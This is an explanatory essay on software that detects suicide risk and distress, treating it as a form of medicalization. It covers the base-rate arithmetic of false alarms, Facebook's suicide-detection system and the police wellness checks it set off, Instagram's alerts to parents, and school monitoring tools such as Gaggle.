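# AI distress detection and wellbeing interventions as a form of medicalization

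## Medicalization, overdiagnosis and the arithmetic of rare events

Distress detection uses software to estimate, from what people write or do, whether they are suicidal, harming themselves or otherwise in serious psychological trouble. Social networks, schools, health services and chatbot companies run such software, and their responses can range from showing a helpline number on the screen to having a police officer sent to the person's door.

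A person might tell ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that they see no reason to be here next week. If the software classes this message as a sign of suicidal risk, the chatbot may urge them to talk to someone they love or to contact 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. If they have already switched on Trusted Contact, an optional feature introduced in May 2026, an alert can also go to the friend or relative they named, NPR (2026) reported. Otherwise, ChatGPT cannot notify anyone. The conversation may also move to one of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to these models in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On some other platforms, the company may call the police to request a wellness check, a visit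 to someone reported to be at risk. If the message scores just below the threshold, the person gets an ordinary reply, even if they were serious.

Four kinds of feature produce these outcomes. Platform suicide-risk detection scans posts, messages or school documents on services that people use for other purposes. Crisis routing passes a message judged sensitive to a different model or a human reviewer, or displays a helpline notice. Mental-health screening applies a questionnaire or predictive model to a whole group of patients, many of whom sought care for something else. A wellbeing nudge is a prompt, such as a break reminder, meant to change how a person uses a product without forcing them to.

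The rules for these features differ a good deal. In *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, the legal scholar Marks contrasts hospitals, which train their algorithms on medical records under US health-privacy law, with corporations, which train theirs on social media and other online data that the law doesn't cover. Marks writes that hospitals publish their methods and use the predictions mainly for research, while corporations keep their software proprietary and use it to trigger interventions. The contrast is broad, and practice on either side may have changed since, but it suggests that oversight is weaker where the software acts on people directly.

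### What medicalization means

All four look, at least at first sight, like medicalization, the process by which a human problem comes to be defined and handled as a medical one. Zola (1972) argued in *The Medicalizing of Society* that medicine was becoming a major institution of social control, taking over ground that religion and then law had held, and that supposedly neutral experts now made final judgments in the name of health rather than virtue. He attributed this to a technological and bureaucratic society that reluctantly relies on experts, and to the labels "healthy" and "ill" becoming relevant to more and more of daily life, rather than to doctors' ambition. He admitted that he could not prove much of this in the traditional sense, since he had picked his observations to make a case.

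Twenty years later Conrad (1992), in *Medicalization and Social Control*, refined the definition. He quotes a later version of Zola's, in which everyday life comes under "medical dominion, influence and supervision", and objects that it assumes the problem must pass to the medical profession. The public came to see alcoholism as a disease, for example, with doctors only marginally involved. For Conrad the test is how people define the problem. Medicalization occurs when they describe it in medical language, understand it through a medical framework or treat it with a medical intervention, and this "may or may not involve the medical profession". One of his historical examples is suicide. In the eighteenth century people lost confidence in diabolical explanations, and suicide became a medical matter more or less by default, though physicians had little to do with the change.

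Conrad distinguishes three levels of medicalization. On the conceptual level, a medical vocabulary is used to define the problem, and few doctors need be involved. On the institutional level, an organisation adopts a medical approach, and physicians may act as gatekeepers while people without medical training do the daily work. On the interactional level, a doctor diagnoses or treats a patient. Crisis routing in a chatbot fits most naturally at the conceptual and institutional levels. Axios reported that OpenAI had arranged for more than 90 physicians in 30 countries to advise on mental-health contexts and help evaluate its models, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the number of mental-health experts at more than 170. None of this requires a doctor to see the user, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, does the routine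 work that Conrad assigned to nonmedical staff.

The word "medicalization" is neutral, according to Conrad, although he concedes that most people who use it mean to complain. Childbirth is the standard counterexample to the view that medicalization is always harmful, because medical care has reduced the deaths of mothers and infants. *Medicalisation and Overdiagnosis* (van Dijk, Faber and colleagues, 2016) treats medicalization as a matter of degree, with a midwife's help at one end and surgery towards the other. One reply to the charge that distress software medicalizes is that a helpline number is not a diagnosis.

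Conrad also cites a 1978 study of how American cities dealt with people drunk in public. Medical rescue units officially processed 77% of the people they dealt with, compared with 14% for the police. The study is old and concerns one kind of trouble, but it suggests that a caring response is not always the lighter one. Conrad also proposes a separate term, "healthicization", for advice on things like exercise and diet that offers behavioural causes and remedies for conditions already considered medical. A break reminder is closer to this kind of advice than to a diagnosis, but the term fits only loosely because long sessions with a chatbot were not a medical matter to begin with.

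### Errors that are easy to confuse

People who complain that distress-detection software flags too many people may mean any of four problems, which have different remedies.

A false positive is a flag on a person who does not meet the criterion the system is meant to detect. For example, a detector for suicidal thoughts might flag a nurse who asked a chatbot about lethal doses of paracetamol for a training leaflet. In principle, somebody could discover the mistake by asking her.

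Overdiagnosis means correctly applying a diagnostic label to a person whom the condition would never have harmed. In thyroid cancer, a much-studied case, better and more frequent scans pick up small tumours that cause no symptoms. The review *Beyond Overdiagnosis* gives an estimate that in regions with high medical resources almost half of the cases in men, and more than 80% of those in women, may be overdiagnoses. The tumours are real, but nobody can tell whether a particular diagnosed person is overdiagnosed, as Hofmann (2017) points out in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*. Clinicians therefore manage all the cases that screening finds in the same way, and people who could never have benefited from treatment receive it too. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* adds that the label alone can bring fear, stigma and trouble with insurance.

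For suicide, the distinction between overdiagnosis and a false positive depends on what the system claims to detect. Suppose a man sincerely tells a chatbot that he has thought about ending his life, then feels better within days without telling anyone else, and never attempts suicide. If the criterion is "has suicidal thoughts", the flag was correct, and any harm from the response resembles overdiagnosis, although nobody diagnosed him. If the criterion is "will attempt suicide", the same flag is a false positive. A company could therefore greatly change its published error rate by redefining the target, without changing the software.

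Threshold creep is the gradual lowering or widening of a criterion to include milder cases. In the 1990s, expert committees lowered the cut-offs for several common conditions. According to *The creation of the health consumer*, the lower cut-offs alone raised the number of potential cases in the United States by 14% for diabetes, 35% for hypertension, 42% for overweight and 86% for high cholesterol.

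The meanings of words can drift as cut-offs do. Psychologists use the term "concept creep" for the spread of a harm-related concept, such as trauma, to milder or new kinds of case. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, give the example of bullying. In the 1970s the term meant intentional, repeated aggression among children against someone weaker. It then spread sideways, to offices and the internet, and downwards, to acts that were unrepeated or unintended. Haslam and colleagues liken medicalization to the sideways spread and overdiagnosis to the downward spread. The parallel is helpful but fits thyroid cancer less well, because the excess diagnoses there come mainly from more scanning rather than a looser idea of cancer.

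Finally, medicalization concerns who has authority over a problem, and it can occur even when detection is perfectly accurate. A system could flag only people in real despair, without ever changing its threshold, and still apply clinical guidelines to problems that an earlier generation would have taken to a priest or a friend.

Counting flags or diagnoses cannot settle which of these is happening. Van Dijk and colleagues noted that the number of people diagnosed with intellectual disability in the Netherlands had held steady for a decade, and concluded that overdiagnosis did not seem to be present. Carter (2017), in *Overdiagnosis*, replied that the standard might all along have given many people a label they would have been better off without, or left many who needed help without it, and that only evidence about outcomes can show which. (Carter uses a wider definition of overdiagnosis than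 the one above: a diagnosis that professionals accept as correct but that brings an unfavourable balance of benefits and harms.) Her objection also applies to distress software. A company's yearly count of flags, whether rising or flat, does not show whether it is overreaching.

### How medical panels redefined common diseases

The best-known evidence of threshold creep in medicine comes from *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013), a study of the panels that write disease definitions. The researchers started from lists of the costliest adult diseases and the best-selling drugs in the United States. For each condition, they looked for the most recent panel between 2000 and April 2013 that had decided on its definition or diagnostic criteria. They found 16 publications on 14 conditions. All six researchers then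 assessed whether the proposed changes would bring more or fewer people under the definition. Ten publications widened the definition, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect.

The widening took three forms. Some panels created a category of pre-disease, as when the 2003 hypertension panel introduced "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure had previously counted as normal. Others lowered a threshold. The depression panel removed the exclusion for recently bereaved people, and the acid reflux panel dropped its severity requirement. The remaining panels introduced earlier diagnosis or more sensitive tests, as with heart attacks and multiple sclerosis. This last form matters for software because a better detector can increase the number of cases even when the written definition doesn't change.

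Fourteen panels published disclosure sections. On average, 75% of their members had financial ties to drug, device or similar companies, and people with such ties chaired twelve of the panels. Members with ties had them to a median of seven companies each. Three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the eleven people on the panel that created the diagnosis of pre-hypertension.

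Moynihan and colleagues say outright that their data cannot prove that money moved the thresholds. They had no comparison group, and the one panel that narrowed its definition, on anaemia in kidney disease, was among the more heavily tied, with 15 of its 17 members disclosing links. They also did not ask whether each change was medically justified, and some surely were. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* grants that lower thresholds and earlier treatment can improve health in many cases, such as the early diagnosis of hypertension.

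Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, from 1980 to 2013. It found no overall loosening of the diagnostic criteria, although particular diagnoses did widen, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism. Creep should therefore be shown criterion by criterion, with dates, rather than assumed.

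The finding that transfers best to distress software is that none of the fifteen panels' publications rigorously assessed the harms of their changes, though six panels briefly mentioned possible harms. A chatbot company sells no drug for distress, so the drug maker's motive does not carry over directly. Its other motives plausibly conflict, since a death after a missed warning may lead to a lawsuit, while constant needless notices may drive users away. But it can change a threshold without assessing the harms just as easily as a panel can. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content the company should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company is "tuning those thresholds". This may be a proper correction, but an outsider would need the old threshold, the new one and the errors at each to distinguish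 it from creep.

### What a flag is worth when true cases are rare

How often a flag is right depends heavily on how rare the thing is that the software looks for. The base rate is the share of the monitored population that truly meets the criterion. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The person who receives an alert wants to know something else, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who truly meet the criterion. It follows from the other three:

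PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line gives the true flags. The bottom line adds the false ones.

In a hypothetical example, a system monitors 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people, are in crisis. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 900 of them and misses 100. With a specificity of 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 people who are not in crisis, or 9,990 people. Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

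Most people are surprised that a fairly good test, one that correctly classifies 90% of people in crisis and 99% of everyone else, can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This happens because there are 999 people not in crisis for each person who is, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true detections. Overall accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, hides this problem. It is just under 99% for this system, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 99.9% while missing every crisis.

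Now suppose that the operator, troubled by the 100 missed people, lowers the threshold. Sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 97%.

| | 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis, flagged | 900 | 950 |
| People in crisis, missed | 100 | 50 |
| People not in crisis, flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 3.1% |

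The change finds 50 more people in crisis and adds 19,980 false flags, or about 400 for each additional person found. The original setting produced about 11 false flags for each true one. The ratio for additional people is the one that matters when deciding whether to change the setting, and it is hidden when all flags are averaged together.

Whether 400 false alarms for each correct flag is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If it adds a helpline number under the chatbot's reply, 400 people see a line of text they did not need and one person may see it when they need it. Many people would readily accept that. If it sends the police, the same ratio looks indefensible, especially since Marks lists an increased risk of suicide and violent confrontation with officers among the possible harms of a false positive. He also notes that a missed case leaves a person without support. He recommends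 linking predictions only to "soft touch" interventions, and the high ratio of false alarms is much of the reason that advice is persuasive.

The base rate in the example is plausible. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, as KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reported. These are indicators in text rather than attempts. If the target were ten times rarer than in the example, at 1 in 10,000, the first system's predictive value would drop below 1%. Among patients of whom 1 in 10 met the criterion, about 91% of the same system's flags would be correct. An error rate measured in a clinic is therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform on the general public.

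A second check can greatly improve the predictive value. If reviewers with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity examined the 10,890 flagged people, they would confirm 810 of the 900 true cases and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, raising the predictive value to roughly 89%. But they would also dismiss another 90 people in crisis whom the software had correctly flagged. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, which is doubtful when both rely on only the same few sentences.

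By contrast, software that scores every message gets many chances to be wrong about the same person. With a specificity of 99.9% per message, and again assuming independent errors, a well person who sends 50 messages a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag in that week. The false-positive rate for the same system can therefore be about fifty times higher per person per week than per message.

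### Five questions for any such system

1. What triggers it? The trigger criterion is the rule or score at which the system intervenes, and the answer should include what the score is supposed to indicate: suicidal thoughts, a coming attempt, or something vaguer such as distress.
2. How often is it wrong, in both directions? Missed crises count here as much as needless flags, and a percentage means little without the base rate and the unit, whether messages, people or weeks.
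3. Has the trigger drifted? The criterion may have come to cover milder cases or new kinds of case, or a more sensitive detector may have had the same effect under unchanged wording.
4. What happens to a person after a flag, and to one flagged in error in particular? They may be able to ignore the response, or they may not learn of it until someone knocks.
5. Who sets the criterion, and who checks it? A company can consult a great many doctors and still be the only party that ever sees the error rates.

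## Facebook's suicide-risk detection and the police visits it set off

In 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, released Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for signs of distress. Anyone who installed it received an alert when a person they followed posted something worrying. Marks, in an early draft of *Artificial Intelligence Based Suicide Prediction*, says it tracked nearly 1.9 million users. The people whose tweets it scanned had not chosen to take part. A bully who installed the app would have received the same alerts as a close friend, and could have learned when someone was at their lowest. Critics also feared that the app would mislabel people and encourage discrimination against those with mental illness. Samaritans withdrew it within days, after an outcry over privacy.

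The psychiatrist John Torous recalled that outcry in Psychiatric News' *Experts React to Facebook's Updated Suicide Prevention Tools*. Facebook avoided one of Radar's problems by sending alerts to its own reviewers rather than to followers. But users still could not opt out of the scanning, and the reviewers could call the police.

### From a post to a police visit

In 2011, Facebook joined with the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a US hotline, to let people report a friend's post, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. The friend then received an email encouraging them to call the Lifeline or chat with a crisis worker. This only works if somebody sees the post and acts in time. In January 2017, a 14-year-old girl in the Miami area broadcast her suicide on Facebook's live-video service for two hours. A friend saw it and alerted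 the police, but help came too late, according to Scientific American's *Can Facebook’s Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?* That March, Facebook announced software that would look for such posts without waiting for a user to report them.

Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) describes the software. The company's engineers first tried a list of keywords and phrases associated with suicide, which failed because people also write things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported and the decisions Facebook's reviewers had made about them. The first version split each post into short chunks of text. It gave a chunk a higher weight if it appeared more often in posts expressing suicidal thoughts, and a negative weight if it appeared more often in other posts. It then scored new posts by combining the weights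 of their chunks.

The engineers first used everything else on Facebook as counterexamples to suicidal posts, and the classifier caught too many harmless posts to be useful to reviewers. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) credits the breakthrough to a smaller set of counterexamples, the posts that users had reported but reviewers had dismissed. Many of these resembled the homework example, so they taught the classifier the distinction it had been missing.

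A second classifier scored the comments under a post. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear when someone was in imminent danger, and "Call anytime" when the case was less urgent. The software fed both scores, along with details such as the hour and the day of the week, into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Using friends' comments is clever, but it plausibly makes the system weaker for people whose friends don't reply, and being isolated doesn't mean they are safe.

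A post with a high enough final score went to a human reviewer. Facebook didn't publish the cut-off. Its engineers wrote that they combined classifiers to "maximize recall" (also called sensitivity), though they also wanted to spare reviewers from false positives.

The software also ranked the queue of reported posts so that reviewers saw the most worrying ones first. Rosen wrote in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that reports the software accelerated reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. If a reviewer judged that the poster was at risk, Facebook showed them helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger looked imminent, a specialised team reviewed the case again and could ask the police or another emergency service to carry out a wellness check. When Marks asked what criteria this team used, a spokeswoman, Emily Cain, described its members' experience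 in law enforcement, suicide hotlines and social services, but gave no criteria.

Human review probably removed many false flags. It was not a fully independent check, though, because the software had learned from reviewers' earlier decisions.

### Thousands of visits and no error rate

In November 2017 Rosen reported that the software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in the previous month. By September 2018 the total was more than 1,000, according to Card. Two months later Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, reported 3,500 reports over the past year, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. Her figure excluded checks that began with a report from another user.

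These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the true total in September was close to 1,000, Facebook must have added about 2,500 cases over roughly the next two months, or nearly 40 a day. More likely, "over 1,000" was a loose minimum, or the company was counting different things.

Davis offered the growth as a sign that the technology was working well. But the count would also have grown if Facebook had lowered its threshold, and it certainly grew in part because the company was extending the software to more countries. Judging whether the system worked would require the share of visits that turned out to be real emergencies, which Facebook didn't release. The published figures are compatible with police having made 700 needless visits that year, if 80% were real emergencies, or 2,800, if 20% were.

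Cain told Marks that Facebook usually did not learn the outcome of a wellness check, because first responders kept it confidential. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, nevertheless described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", in a statement that Advisory Board quotes from a *New York Times* investigation. Confidentiality is a fair excuse for incomplete data, but it doesn't explain why Facebook withheld the share of the software's flags that its own reviewers dismissed, which it must have been able to calculate.

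The company said just as little about missed crises. Its engineers conceded that the classifier missed some posts that truly expressed suicidal thoughts, but gave no rate. In an interview quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017), a Facebook product manager claimed that the software was more accurate than users' reports, but gave no figures. "Accurate" presumably meant that reviewers agreed with the software more often than with users. It could not have meant that the software was better at finding people who went on to attempt suicide, because Facebook mostly had no way to identify them.

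Facebook left the European Union out of the system from the start. AFP's *Facebook trains artificial intelligence to spot suicidal signs* (2017) attributed this to privacy rules that restrict the use of data, and Facebook later told the *New York Times* that EU law limits the collection of personal health details. This explanation is awkward because the company has also maintained that detecting suicidal posts does not amount to collecting health data. The two positions may be compatible if EU law defines health data more broadly than Facebook does, but the company could then run the same software on Americans' posts without treating the results as health information.

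### Marks's case against the system

Marks calls the hospitals' work "medical suicide prediction" and the companies' "social suicide prediction". In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the published version of his article, he argues that Facebook was making judgments with medical consequences without being subject to the rules that govern medicine. A hospital study of suicide prediction needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people being studied. Facebook had an internal ethics board, but chose when to consult it.

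His most damaging criticism is that Facebook's software may have learned to predict what worries users and reviewers rather than who is in danger. Hospital researchers can check patients' later records for suicide attempts, but Facebook had only users' reports and its reviewers' reactions to train on. If reviewers regularly misread a certain kind of dark joke, the software would learn the same mistake, and an audit that compared its flags with reviewers' decisions would count those errors as successes.

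Whether suicide prediction counts as medical or social depends more on the institution doing it than on the technology. From 2011 to 2015 the US Department of Veterans Affairs ran the Durkheim Project, which monitored the social media accounts of veterans who had opted in. Its researchers built their model from clinical notes, including those of veterans who had died by suicide, and clinicians could read the posts behind each risk score. Health-privacy law applied throughout. One weakness was that the model learned from doctors' notes but scored posts written by veterans. Still, the project shows that an institution can scan social media for suicide risk with people's consent.

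Like Facebook, other organisations outside medicine disclosed little about how they predicted risk. Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers counselling by text message, claimed that its algorithm could identify 86% of high-risk texters from a single message. Marks points out that the charity had neither released its data nor explained what "high-risk" meant. Without that definition, outsiders can learn very little from the 86% figure.

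Marks also told NPR that people who fear a visit from the police might stop talking openly about suicide online, which could cut them off from support. This is plausible, although he offers no evidence that it has happened. It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that hardly any users knew about the scanning, since people can't be deterred by scanning they don't know about. Cain said that people opted in by using Facebook, but the company's data policy did not include the word "suicide" and mentioned only using data to detect when someone "needs help". If Facebook had explained the system properly, as Marks wanted, more people might have been deterred from speaking openly.

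He went further in the *New York Times*, arguing that the software amounts to the practice of medicine because it can lead to a compulsory psychiatric evaluation. In Card's article, Dan Muriello, one of the engineers, says, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis." Both men have a point, since a call from Facebook can end with someone in a psychiatric ward even though nobody at the company has diagnosed anything.

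### What happens when the police arrive

The *New York Times* reviewed four police reports on calls from Facebook. In one case, in Ohio, officers found a woman whose post had been marked as suicidal. She told them she was not having suicidal thoughts, but they said she had to go to a hospital for screening and that they would take her against her will if she refused.

The public accounts don't establish that this was a false positive. People at risk sometimes hide it, often because they fear this outcome. The accounts also don't make clear whether the software or another user flagged her post. Either way, the case is troubling because her denial did not help her. Officers who fear leaving a suicidal person alone have a strong incentive to disbelieve a denial, so a person flagged in error may have no way to correct the mistake when the police arrive.

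Some wellness checks go much worse. In January 2018, police in Kansas answered an emergency call about John Albers, a high-school student who had reportedly threatened to kill himself on a video call. An officer fired 13 shots into the family minivan as it left the garage, killing him. That May, people who had seen two worrying tweets by Chelsea Manning, the former army intelligence analyst, contacted the police, and security footage shows officers entering her apartment with guns drawn. Marks cites both cases, but neither began with Facebook's software, and they don't show how often checks go this badly.

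*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes the broadest figure, which comes from the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen. Between 2015 and early August 2020, police in the United States killed 1,362 people who were experiencing mental health issues, 23% of everyone they killed. This is strong evidence that encounters with police are dangerous for people in crisis. But the figure covers every kind of encounter, including those that began with a crime, and we can't calculate the risk per visit without knowing the number of encounters. Marks adds that suicide risk is raised shortly after people enter or leave a psychiatric hospital. That is harder to interpret, because people mostly enter these hospitals when their risk is already high.

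The danger of alerting police also depends on where the person lives. In 2018 a Facebook employee in Texas reportedly alerted police in India to a 21-year-old man who had posted a suicide note, and officers went to his home. In Singapore, when Marks was writing, a person who attempted suicide could face up to a year in prison.

### Barnett and Torous's proposal

In February 2019, biostatistician Ian Barnett and Torous, the psychiatrist who had brought up Samaritans Radar, published a friendlier criticism of Facebook in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*. They praised the company's ambition but wanted it to follow the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts.

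Facebook's software compared each post with patterns drawn from all its users. Barnett and Torous also proposed adding a model for each person, trained on that person's past posts and comments, to track changes in their risk. This would help detect a sudden change in a normally cheerful person without singling out someone for joking about death as they do every day.

Marks rejected the idea in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*. Facebook said it scored pieces of content rather than people, and deleted scores too low for review within 30 days. A personal model would require it to keep a lasting mental-health profile of every user. Marks also thought such a model would not work, arguing that the errors came from poor training data and that a personal model would have the same errors. Many people attempt suicide on impulse, with no earlier warning in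 their posts that the model could learn from.

His privacy objection is persuasive, but he is more confident about what caused the errors than the evidence allows. Nobody outside Facebook knew how many errors there were or what caused them. A personal baseline might well reduce false positives from people who habitually joke, even with imperfect training data. But without data on outcomes, nobody could have checked whether it had helped. Barnett and Torous's call for outside review was the more useful part of their paper.

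### The defence

Facebook's central argument was that waiting for friends to report a post leads to deaths. Its engineers wrote that users never reported many suicidal posts, or reported them too late. Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis (2017), in *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*, add that hearing from people who care is one of the best ways to prevent suicide, and that Facebook is unusually well placed to connect a person in distress with friends. This is a good argument for prompting people to contact a friend, but a weaker one for sending police. Davis defended the secrecy to NPR by saying that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That may justify withholding the exact signals, but publishing an error rate seems unlikely to help anyone do this.

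Suicide-prevention groups mostly supported the company. Rosen says Facebook developed the approach with SAVE (Suicide Awareness Voices of Education), the Lifeline and Forefront Suicide Prevention, and with people who had considered or attempted suicide. John Draper, director of the Lifeline, which had advised Facebook and received money from it, said that Facebook had "always been way ahead of the pack".

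*On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, by the legal scholar Toomey, is the best independent defence of the system. Toomey argues that Marks confuses treating suicidal people, which is medicine, with finding people in immediate danger, which is emergency work that the police already do. Relatives, neighbours and passers-by call the police every day. They raise false alarms and miss real crises, yet no one asks them to follow health-privacy law. In his view, the software only has to do somewhat better than they do. He also opposes an opt-in system because he suspects that the people most at risk would not join.

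Toomey is right to compare the algorithm with worried friends rather than with perfection. But he admits that he has no idea how effective it is, so he can't say whether it does better than they do. The software added some 3,500 cases in a year to those that friends and relatives were already reporting, rather than replacing them, so any false alarms it raised were additional. Toomey also says he knew of no dangerous escalation in the many welfare checks made while he worked for the Cornell University police, which is reassuring but covers only one campus force.

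### Instagram's alerts to parents

In September 2021 Facebook added notes to its two main articles on the system, warning that the information may be outdated and stating that the algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any condition. *AI-based Suicide Alerts*, which cites work from 2021, found no public research on the programme's accuracy, scale or effectiveness.

In February 2026, Meta announced that it would alert parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their child repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Instagram was already blocking such searches and showing helplines instead, and teenagers still see those helplines. At the time, Meta was under pressure from a Los Angeles trial over whether its products addict young users and from Britain's Online Safety Act, as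 City AM's *Instagram to alert parents over teens’ harmful searches* describes.

Meta alerts parents after "a few searches within a short period of time", according to its *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). The company did not specify how many, CBS News' *Instagram to alert parents when teens search for info on suicide* noted. Meta consulted its advisory group on suicide and self-harm about the threshold, and admits that it will sometimes alert parents without real cause. It also worries that too many alerts would make them "less useful overall", The Record reported. Meta gives no numbers for either side of this trade-off.

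A search is weaker evidence of distress than a post, because a teenager may be looking for help, worrying about a friend or doing homework. But a mistaken alert to a parent is far easier to correct than one that brings the police, because the parent can ask the teenager about it. Meta also avoided Radar's secrecy by telling both the parents and the teenagers enrolled in supervision before the alerts began. Some of Radar's other problem remains, because a parent, like a follower, may be part of the reason for the distress.

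British charities and campaigners disagreed about the alerts. Vicki Shotbolt, who runs the family organisation Parent Zone, welcomed them as a source of peace of mind. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, said they could do more harm than good. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, expected them to leave parents panicked and unprepared for the conversation that follows, according to Philenews' *Instagram*. Meta sends guidance with each alert, which may help. Neither side had data on what parents do when they receive one. The alerts miss teenagers whose families haven't turned on supervision and those who never search.

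When Meta announced the feature, it was already building a version for conversations with its AI assistant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram to alert parents if their teens search for suicide or self-harm* (2026). Within eight months, by late October 2026, the alerts also covered searches on Facebook, according to Broderick's *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches* (2026), and Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) lists Meta AI as well. Outsiders cannot tell whether the alerts also came to cover milder behaviour, because Meta never disclosed how many searches originally triggered one. The company also does not appear to have published an error rate for these alerts, or for the older system that can end with a call to the police.

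## School software that scans pupils' writing for signs of self-harm

Some of the most detailed figures on distress alerts come from American public school districts because, unlike Facebook and Instagram, they have to answer records requests. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, Lurye (2025) found that the companies selling the software do not disclose their false-alarm rates, and that outsiders can learn these rates only where a school tracks the data itself.

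The software is common. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, in which nine in ten secondary-school teachers said their schools monitored pupils online. That figure covers monitoring of any kind, so fewer schools presumably scan for self-harm. But a researcher at RAND, a US policy institute, says in its *Equity and Social Policy* (2024) that a majority of districts seem to use programs meant to identify pupils at risk of suicide, and that most people probably don't know about them.

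### From a pupil's document to a phone call

The best-documented product is Gaggle, which covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how it works. The software scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop or tablet at any hour, and on their own devices whenever they log into a school account. A machine-learning model looks for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, and sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If the danger looks imminent, Gaggle telephones school officials and, in the rare cases where nobody answers, may ask the police for a wellness check.

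GoGuardian Beacon and Securly do much the same job. O'Daffer and colleagues compared the websites of fourteen such vendors in 2024. The table combines their findings with press accounts, including The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

| | Gaggle | GoGuardian Beacon | Securly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | School accounts and web browsing, including on pupils' own devices | School accounts and web browsing on school devices | School accounts, web browsing, social media and some personal accounts |
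| How it finds a problem | Machine learning | Website doesn't explain | Keywords, language and image analysis; also gives each pupil a "wellness" or "risk" score |
| Human review before the school hears | Yes, according to the company | Yes | None listed |
| After hours | Phones school contacts, then possibly police | Alerts school contacts; districts often ask police to check on the pupil | Alerts school contacts |

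Company websites are advertising and can overstate or understate what a company does. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle claims that "trained safety professionals" check every flag. Plaintiffs in a Kansas lawsuit allege that Gaggle outsources this work to contractors.

Twelve of the fourteen vendors monitor pupils around the clock, but schools aren't always staffed. RAND researchers wrote in TIME that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the local police at weekends and on holidays. The day a pupil writes something could therefore determine whether a counsellor or a police officer responds.

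### One district's alerts

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle in 2023 under a three-year contract worth about $162,000. In one ten-month period, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts, about four a day. Lurye reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

That makes about 800 non-issues and 400 alerts that officials thought worth some attention. Because true crises are rare, a predictive value of one in three is better than it sounds. But these alerts should already have passed Gaggle's reviewers, so the software's flags were presumably wrong more often than that. The reviewers work from a screenshot of the text the software scored, while a school official can ask the teacher what the assignment was. This is probably why so many alerts were found to be non-issues only once they reached the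 school.

The one-in-three figure also counts any alert worth attention as a success. Lawrence officials say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if "dozens" meant 99, all within those ten months, they would be only about 8% of the alerts. Neither figure gives an error rate for self-harm alone, because Gaggle also looks for drug use, violence and nudity, and the published totals don't separate these.

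It is unknown how many pupils the other 400 alerts concerned, how many of those pupils saw a counsellor, or whether counselling helped. Some of the 800 alerts judged to be non-issues may have been real, since a pupil can persuade a worried adult that nothing is wrong. Calculating the software's specificity would require knowing how many pupils who were not at risk, or how many harmless documents, it left unflagged, and calculating its sensitivity would require a record of pupils who were in danger but never set off an alert.

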